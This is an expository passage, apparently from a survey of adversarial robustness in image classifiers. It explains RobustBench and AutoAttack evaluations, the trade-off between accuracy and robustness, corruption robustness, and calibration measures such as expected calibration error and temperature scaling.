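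Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke many recent defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. Several of those defences came from researchers who had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

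### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank classifiers on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same limits as CIFAR-10 (8/255 per value, or an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5), and ImageNet has the tighter limit of 4/255.

Croce and colleagues admit only models that a standard attack can test fairly:

- The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general. Otherwise the tester has to rely on attacks that work without gradients, which are weaker, or build a special attack for each defence.
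- The model must give the same output every time it sees the same image. Randomness makes the gradient noisy and weakens standard attacks. It also complicates the definition of robust accuracy, since a model might label an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image. Computing a gradient through such a procedure is very difficult or very expensive.

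These rules exclude some defences that might work, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the ranking, but they preferred a reliable score for fewer models. Later research supports their caution about randomness. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image, then uses an image generator to remove it, hoping to remove the adversarial change too. Talluri describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025), who found that earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too few random runs. When they corrected both faults, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several runs.

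Researchers who submit a model must provide a public paper and share the trained network so that the RobustBench team can run AutoAttack independently. The team may temporarily list a model without this check but marks it as unverified.

A separate leaderboard covers corruption robustness. Its tables also have a column headed "robust accuracy", which can mislead because no adversary is involved. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 73.46% on this leaderboard and 0.00% on the adversarial ones.

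### The reliability flag

An attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who can only submit images. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeds where the gradient attacks failed, the gradient attacks were probably weaker than they should have been.

Croce and colleagues saw this with a defence by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced the figure to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 percentage points of that drop. The RobustBench team then ran Square Attack on the same model from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

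AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have run. RobustBench marks such entries as potentially unreliable and encourages other researchers to attack them. The warning cannot identify a model that resists all four of AutoAttack's attacks but is vulnerable to a different one.

### Reading a row of the leaderboard

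The top row of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for changes of up to 8/255, as Croce and colleagues printed it in their paper, was for a network from March 2021:

| Standard accuracy | AutoAttack robust accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | AutoAttack potentially unreliable | Extra data | Architecture | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% | No | Yes | WideResNet-70-16 | Preprint |

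Before any attack, the network classified 9,223 of the 10,000 test images correctly and 777 incorrectly. Known attacks caused it to misclassify 2,567 of the 9,223 (27.8%), leaving 6,656 that it classified correctly under every attack tried. AutoAttack alone left 6,658, and a further attack by the network's developers caused two more errors. "Extra data" means that the developers trained on images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set, which usually raises both accuracies. The architecture column gives the network's type and size, and this network is very large.

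Nobody has proved that any of the 6,656 images is safe. A network's lead over one in a lower row may also come partly from its larger size or extra training data, not just its training method. Small leads mean little, because even with 10,000 test images, the random choice of images alone gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. Some papers test fewer images to save time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024, for which the margin can reach three points.

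Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a high score does not make a model safe to deploy, because small norm-limited changes and common corruptions may not represent every realistic threat. Talluri cites Dai and colleagues (2023), who tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Judged by the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

### The highest scores

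In the model tables of Croce and colleagues' RobustBench documentation, which list papers up to 2024, these networks are at the top:

| Dataset and limit | Network | Date of paper | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
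| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | Swin-L | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The tables cover the models that RobustBench offers for download. The full leaderboard has a few more, and newer networks may have overtaken these.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and half the perturbation limit of CIFAR-10, so the scores of 59.68% on ImageNet and 73.71% on CIFAR-10 do not show that robustness is harder to achieve on ImageNet. The runner-up on ImageNet scored 59.56%, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 that RobustBench uses for that dataset. The order of the two networks could easily reverse on new photographs.

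Ordinary networks had 0.00% robust accuracy in both CIFAR-10 rankings and on ImageNet. This upper bound is exact for the images tested, because robust accuracy cannot be lower than zero.

### Does AutoAttack still overestimate robustness?

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard test. But AutoAttack's settings have been public since 2020, so developers can, deliberately or not, end up with defences that suit those particular attacks.

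There is some evidence that AutoAttack misses adversarial examples. According to Talluri, an attack by Guo and colleagues (2024) beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack targets a form of gradient masking in which one part of the loss outweighs another and steers the attack in a poor direction. The margins may be small, since breaking a single extra image would count as beating AutoAttack. Talluri also cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that gradient masking can arise under certain training settings in TRADES, a widely used method of robust training, so the problem is not limited to unusual defences.

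A more puzzling case is a technique by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. It adds a step to a network that has already had robust training. When an internal value is close to its average over the training images, the step replaces it with the average, so that an attacker cannot exploit small variations around it. Amini and colleagues reported higher AutoAttack scores in four settings, but the figures in Croce and colleagues' tables are lower:

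| Setting | Before MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, as reported | With MeanSparse, in RobustBench's tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In every setting, the RobustBench figure is below the unmodified network's score, so the reported improvement has become a small loss. Amini and colleagues note that the added step passes back a gradient of zero for the values it replaces, which might have weakened the gradient attacks. If so, AutoAttack overestimated these networks' robust accuracy by two to three percentage points, and a stronger attack later corrected the figures. But the cause is unclear, and a difference in how the two teams set up the networks could also explain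 the discrepancy.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that searches directly for a change that gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one, without using a substitute such as cross-entropy. On the networks tested, it produced the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack. Because the two attacks work differently, their agreement makes a large hidden error less likely for those networks, though both could still miss the same adversarial examples. An error of a few percentage points seems plausible for some leaderboard entries, but one as large as that for Xiao and colleagues' model seems unlikely for a conventional network that follows RobustBench's rules.

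### People and the CIFAR-10 record

The network with the 73.71% record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the 2024 paper that put average human accuracy at 90.46%. The human figure comes from a small experiment in which three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled only the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong. The researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, since the network had. The 90.46% figure therefore implies that the three people were right on about 64% of the images they saw. GPT-4 was right on 44.12%, which gives it 85.31% overall on the same assumption.

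This comparison does not show that people have a robust accuracy of 90%. The attacks searched for changes that would fool the network, and people then looked at the results. The paper acknowledges that nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person. Such a search would presumably lower the human score.

The experiment is better evidence that some of the benchmark's images are unfair. The researchers accepted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. For 39% of the 727 images that failed this test, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. One attacked picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to the participants.

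Without the 727 invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so invalid images do not explain why the network trails people. The paper also estimated that matching human performance with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

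### One number, a curve or a typical distance

A score at 8/255 doesn't measure how a model behaves at 2/255 or 12/255. Dong and colleagues (2020) instead drew robustness curves, which show accuracy as the limit increases. Another approach is to report how large a change must be before the model fails. RoBIC, a benchmark from 2021, uses the "half-distortion", roughly the size of change at which half of the attacks succeed.

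All of these come from the same underlying quantity. Let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model mislabel image $i$, with $r_i=0$ if the model gets the image wrong to begin with. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy at limit }\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[r_i>\varepsilon].$$

A leaderboard score is the value of this formula at one limit, and a robustness curve plots the value at many limits. The curve starts at standard accuracy, where the limit is zero, and never rises as the limit increases. The median of the $r_i$ is the limit at which robust accuracy falls to about half.

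The choice of summary statistic can change which model looks better. In a made-up example, two models are tested on five images. The smallest changes that cause a misclassification, in brightness steps of 1/255, are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 for model A and 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5 for model B.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 60% | 60% |
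| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 40% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 20% | 0% |
| Median smallest change | 3/255 | 5/255 |

Model A wins on a leaderboard with a limit of 8/255, and model B wins at 4/255 and on the median.

The ranking of real training methods can change just as sharply from one limit to another, so results at a single limit may give no sign of a collapse at another. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports AutoAttack results at several limits, with separately trained networks for each. At 4/255, networks trained on the simple one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 61.58%, compared with 59.81% for a variant that adds noise during training. At 8/255, the one-step method scored 0.00% and the variant 41.65%, although the one-step networks still labelled 84.89% of unmodified images correctly.

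A single strict limit can also hide differences among weak models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many properties of image classifiers, uses a milder test because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without robust training to below 10%. Smaller limits can also separate such models. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how performance declines as the limit increases.

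Curves and typical distances are only as reliable as the attacks used to compute them. An attack that misses the smallest successful change makes $r_i$ look too large, which raises both the curve and the median. Croce and colleagues criticised Dong and colleagues' benchmark for leaving out some of the best attacks and, in a few cases, suggesting more robustness than the defences' own developers had claimed.

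## How robust accuracy relates to ordinary accuracy

Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary is allowed to leave an image unchanged. But standard accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum robust accuracy, so a network that labels 90% of unmodified images correctly could have any robust accuracy from 0% to 90%.

Undefended networks tend to fall near the bottom of that range. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a standard accuracy of 93.81% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A ten-step gradient attack with a limit of 0.031, about 8/255, reduced this to 0.00%. Some defences do no better. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.34% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for a published defence that penalises steep gradients during training.

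Standard accuracy is also a poor guide to which of two networks is more robust. Yang and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on handwritten digits, with standard accuracies of 99.20% and 99.51%. Under attack they scored 59.83% and 86.01%, so a 0.31-point lead grew to 26 points. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found the opposite pattern among 18 ImageNet networks, where the more accurate ones were generally less robust.

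### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error, the share of inputs that a model gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong before any change. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across a decision boundary. Every failure belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the two shares add up to the robust error.

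For the 2021 RobustBench leader, the natural error was 100 − 92.23 = 7.77 points and the boundary error was 92.23 − 66.58 = 25.65 points, which makes 33.42 points in all. The same subtraction works for other CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cat" | 90.00 | 0.00 | 90.00 |
| Ordinary network of Yang and colleagues | 6.19 | 93.81 | 100.00 |
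| Robust network of Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 12.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 |
| RobustBench leader, 2021 | 7.77 | 25.65 | 33.42 |
| Record network, 2024 | 6.32 | 19.97 | 26.29 |

The boundary errors of the three robust networks are minimum figures, since a stronger attack might find more failures. In all three, about three quarters of the total error is boundary error, in which the network labels an image correctly until someone attacks it. Developers have reduced both kinds of error at a similar pace.

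Zhang and colleagues also gave a small example in which the two errors conflict. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ there are ten stripes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but a shift of 0.1 takes any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so its robust error is lower, at 50%.

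The perturbation set here is too large for the problem, as it was for the handwritten 3 that became an 8. Moving 0.25 to 0.35 changes the correct label, so the well-informed classifier should change its answer. The example therefore does not show that robust and ordinary accuracy conflict for images whose correct label the attack leaves unchanged.

### Choosing a balance during training

The decomposition led Zhang and colleagues to TRADES, the robust training method mentioned earlier. For each training image, TRADES minimises

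$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss, which penalises wrong answers. The other term penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the original and the altered image, whether or not either is correct. The number $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. If the weight is very large, the model minimises the total loss by giving every image the same answer.

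Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $1/\lambda$ and attacked each one with 20 gradient steps:

| Weight on stability ($1/\lambda$) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by a quarter of a point, perhaps because the task is easier. The loss in standard accuracy for a given gain in robustness therefore depends on the task and on how robust the model already is.

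### One reliable feature and many weak ones

A better training method might avoid this price. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict can lie in the data instead, where no training method could remove it. They constructed a two-class problem with a label $y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and inputs made up as follows:

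$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

The feature $x_1$ predicts the label fairly reliably. Each of the other $d$ features is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted only slightly towards the correct side.

Suppose that $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only $x_1$, which is right 95% of the time.

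An adversary that can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03 relative to the correct label, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ stays at 95%, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no clever combination of the features escapes the problem. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, and the adversary can shift each feature by at least $2\eta$, then

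$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, the right-hand side is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, so the two can be equal.

The factor of 19 comes from the 5% of inputs on which $x_1$ is misleading. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it has to go against $x_1$ on at least four fifths of these misleading inputs, using the weak features. The adversary shifts the weak features until they look like those of the opposite class. An input with a correct $x_1$ then looks just like an input of the opposite class with a misleading one, so the classifier goes against $x_1$ at least 80% of the time, this time wrongly. Of the 95% of inputs with a correct $x_1$,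 it gets at most a fifth right, which is 19% of all inputs. On the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong class.

More training data would not help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, in a problem of this kind, ordinary training gives one common type of linear classifier over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Training the same type of classifier against the adversary gives 95% for both.

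Their experiments on real images showed a similar but less tidy pattern. With few training examples, training on attacked images sometimes raised standard accuracy, especially for handwritten digits, presumably because the altered images served as extra examples. With the full training sets, the same training lowered standard accuracy.

People recognise objects accurately and small changes to an image rarely fool them, which suggests that robustness need not reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network that stops using those features should lose some accuracy.

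### How far apart are real images?

Yang and colleagues answered that photographs are unlike this constructed problem. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest one with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The closest pair was 0.212 apart, or about 54 brightness steps, while an adversary is usually allowed to change each value by at most eight. In CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and a subset of ImageNet, the classes were at least three times as far apart as the usual limit on the adversary, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images.

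They then proved that if all members of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and able to withstand every change smaller than $r$. One such classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. In CIFAR-10, an attacked cat picture is at most eight steps from the original cat, but at least 54 − 8 = 46 steps from every training picture with another label, so the nearest member is still a cat.

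The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not contradict this, because their classes overlap. A bell curve extends indefinitely in both directions, and $x_1$ is sometimes wrong, so members of opposite classes can be almost identical. Their adversary can also move an input the full distance between the centres of the two classes, whereas the adversary on CIFAR-10 can move an input across only a small part of the gap that Yang and colleagues measured.

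Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. Their proof gives limited support for this, because its classifier needs a complete list of each class's members. A new photograph of a cat is not on any list, and the nearest picture in the training set may well be of a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finite datasets cannot guarantee perfect results on new images. Two images also count as 54 steps apart if a single pixel value differs by that much, so this separation is easy to achieve, and two photographs of the same cat might differ by more.

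In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, each invalid image was within eight steps of the original. So an adversary can stay within that limit and still change some photographs enough that people no longer see the original object, such as a horse. Measuring distances between existing photographs cannot detect this. A network that kept the original label for all such images would score well on the benchmark but disagree with people.

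Yang and colleagues are more convincing about what goes wrong in practice. One of their networks, trained on attacked images, withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.51% of test images. A network with a gap this large has room to improve on new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the robust accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network from 48.58% to 52.32%. Its standard accuracy rose from 84.46% to 84.69%, still about nine points below the ordinary network's 93.81%.

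The dispute is still open. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use an inequality from quantum mechanics to argue that a model cannot be both arbitrarily accurate on inputs near a class boundary and uniformly insensitive to small changes. The inequality limits the spread of certain quantities computed from the model's loss, but it does not directly give a maximum robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 or any other dataset, so it does little to settle the dispute about real images.

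### More data and better training

Better training has so far raised both standard and robust accuracy, so either the trade-off does not come entirely from the data or networks have not yet reached the limit the data imposes. Croce and colleagues found that extra training images ease the trade-off. The paper behind the 2021 RobustBench leader also described a network trained with computer-generated images but no additional real ones. It reached 88.50% standard and 64.64% robust accuracy, which is 3.73 and 1.94 points below the leader. The two networks differ somewhat in size, so the comparison is not exact.

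Earlier CIFAR-10 projects had used up to 50 million generated images. The 2024 record network used 300 million and beat the 2021 leader on both ordinary and robust accuracy. But its developers did not expect robust accuracy to pass the ceiling of about 90% mentioned earlier, even with unlimited images of perfect quality.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested existing ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images, which makes their scores easier to compare. Two of the networks use the Swin-B architecture and have 87.8 million parameters each. The one from 2022 scored 75.3% on unmodified images and 38.8% under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. The one from 2024 did better on both measures, scoring 79.1% and 53.1%. Standard accuracy alone was also a poor guide to robustness among these defended networks. Three with standard accuracies between 75.0%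 and 75.3% had robust accuracies of 38.8%, 47.0% and 53.6%.

Robust networks still pay a price, which papers often leave out by comparing them only with other robust networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the standard accuracy of 186 robust networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary ones. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Setting | Gap to an ordinary network of similar design | Gap to the best ordinary network |
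|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The middle column is the better estimate of how much accuracy robust training loses, because the best ordinary networks also benefit from other designs and sometimes from enormous training sets. But Bunzel found an exact match in design for only about half of the networks and used a similar design for nearly all the others. Limiting the CIFAR-100 comparison to exact matches reduces the gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points. In two of the four settings, the best robust networks are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.40 points.

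The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average robust network published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of the time. For robust networks from 2024, the average gap was about 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from about 12 points to 8, although it had been 6 in 2023. These averages partly reflect which networks people chose to submit. Bunzel also notes that the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the 2026 figures are new measurements of older methods.

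Whether robustness is worth the loss in ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly meet ordinary street signs. Suppose that every error does equal harm and that an attack always defeats the ordinary network. Their best network without dropout then makes fewer errors than their ordinary one only if attackers alter more than about 16% of all images. The break-even point is about 4.5% for the 2021 RobustBench leader when it is compared with an ordinary network of similar design, for which Bunzel uses an accuracy of 95.34%. Errors caused by an attacker usually do more harm than random ones, which would lower both figures.

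### Corruptions and new photographs

Most damage to images has no attacker behind it. ImageNet-C tests for this by applying 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, to ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. This gives 75 conditions, and corruption robustness is the average accuracy over all of them:

$$\text{corruption robustness}=\frac{1}{15\times5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{accuracy}(c,s)$$

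An average can hide a serious weakness. If a classifier scores 90% in each of 74 conditions and 15% in heavy fog, its average is still 89%. An adversary who could choose the condition would always choose fog, and accuracy would be at most 15%.

Accuracy can also fall when the images are undamaged but come from a different source than the training images, which researchers call distribution shift. A classifier trained on one website's photographs may do worse on another's. There is no original image to compare with the new one, and so no $\delta$ to limit, so testers measure standard accuracy on a new set of labelled images. Usage varies, and according to Wang and colleagues, the German standard mentioned earlier counts such differences between development and deployment data as part of corruption robustness.

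Croce and colleagues tested RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks on three such collections: CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions to the original test images; CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set; and CINIC-10, whose images come from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher standard accuracy on all three. On CIFAR-10-C, robust networks were often significantly more accurate than ordinary ones, especially if they had been trained against changes limited by $\ell_2$ distance. Networks that resisted attacks better on the original images also tended to resist them better on the three collections.

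These correlations do not prove that resistance to attack improves performance on new photographs. Croce and colleagues note that networks with higher robust accuracy often have higher standard accuracy too, and that extra training data improves both. The correlation also does not hold outside robust networks. RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels most corrupted images correctly but has zero robust accuracy, so a good corruption score is not evidence of resistance to attack.

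Even on the original test images, an overall score can hide large differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that classes with high standard accuracy usually had high robust accuracy too. Deer were an exception: when the adversary could shift every pixel value by up to 8/255, robust accuracy on deer dropped much further than the class's standard accuracy would suggest.

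## How robustness differs from calibration

Standard accuracy and robust accuracy depend only on which label a classifier chooses. Calibration also depends on the classifier's confidence in that label, which can change a lot while the label stays the same.

### Expected calibration error

Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$ between 0 and 1,

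$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{y}=y\mid\hat{p}=p\big)=p.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the correct label and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. No finite test set can confirm this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few predictions share the same one. Testers instead sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

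$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. In a made-up example, 1,000 predictions fall into three of ten equal bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 |
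| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 91% | 6 points | 4.2 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 6.7%. The classifier is overconfident in all three bins. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (10 points here). This is a worst case over groups of predictions and doesn't involve an adversary.

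ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike. If a classifier is 10 points overconfident in one bin and 10 points underconfident in another of the same size, its average confidence across the two bins equals its accuracy, but its ECE across them is 10%. Opposite errors within a single bin do cancel, so ECE can miss them.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. The classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 picture would have an ECE of almost zero if it always reported a confidence just above 10%.

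Guo and colleagues found that large networks of the 2010s were usually overconfident. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, an old five-layer network, had an expected calibration error of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had one of 16.53%. They traced this partly to the loss, which keeps falling as confidence in the correct class rises. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training mostly raises its confidence. In one of their experiments, this late stage cut the test error from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

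### Calibrated but fragile, robust but underconfident

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on unmodified images and still have no adversarial robustness. Suppose a classifier is always 90% confident and labels 90% of unmodified images correctly. All its predictions fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Now suppose an adversary can find a permitted change to every image that produces a wrong label and leaves the confidence at 90%. The classifier's robust accuracy is 0%, and its ECE on the attacked images is |0 − 0.9| = 0.9.

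Expected calibration error (ECE) under attack depends on which successful input changes the attacker picks. If an attack made every prediction wrong and lowered the model's confidence to 20%, the ECE would be 0.2 and robust accuracy would be 0%. An ECE measured under one attack is therefore not a worst case unless the attack was designed to make calibration as bad as possible.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports robustness and calibration on separate axes for versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 2/255, the paper's proposed training method had the highest robust accuracy and a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than existing methods. So one model can improve on both, although AutoAttack searches for inputs that produce wrong labels, not for those that produce the worst calibration.

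Conversely, a classifier can be robust but poorly calibrated. For example, one might label 90% of images correctly under every permitted change but always be 40% confident. Its robust accuracy is high, at 90%, but its confidence implies that it mislabels most images, and its ECE is 0.5.

A stricter definition of robustness does not remove the difference. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a kind of robustness that limits how far a permitted change may move all of a model's probabilities:

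$$\sup_{x'\in\Delta_\varepsilon(x)}D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le\delta$$

$D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, $\Delta_\varepsilon(x)$ contains the permitted versions of the input, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. A classifier that assigns 99% probability to "cat" for every picture meets this definition with $\delta=0$. On CIFAR-10 it is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is 0.89.

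### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, removes most overconfidence. It divides all the raw scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat{p}=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With the earlier scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 84% to 63%. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ using labelled images kept out of training. Scaling reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 4.6% to 0.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100.

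Rescaling the scores with a temperature leaves every label unchanged, so standard accuracy and robust accuracy stay the same, and no temperature can make the fragile classifier resist an attack. Rescaling can still improve calibration. If the robust classifier has 40% confidence and the other nine classes share the remaining 60% equally, a temperature of about 0.41 raises its confidence to 90% and cuts its ECE from 0.5 to almost zero.

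Temperature scaling assumes that the images used to choose $T$ are similar to those the classifier will later process. An attack breaks that assumption, and an ordinary change in the source of the images can too. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data shifted. The 2021 paper also recommends temperature scaling for comparing models, because differences in their overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration.

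### Calibration of the RobustBench networks

In 2021, Croce and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks on unmodified images, using 15 bins. Networks trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$-bounded changes had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. The worst had an ECE of about 70%. If a network with that ECE had a standard accuracy of 85% and were underconfident throughout, its average confidence would be 15%, close to the 10% confidence of a uniform guess among ten classes.

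Most of the robust networks were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found ordinary networks to be overconfident. Croce and colleagues inferred the underconfidence from the temperature that minimised each network's ECE, which was a temperature below 1 for most of the robust networks. The only overconfident networks in the comparison were the ordinary one and a robust one trained to maximise the margin.

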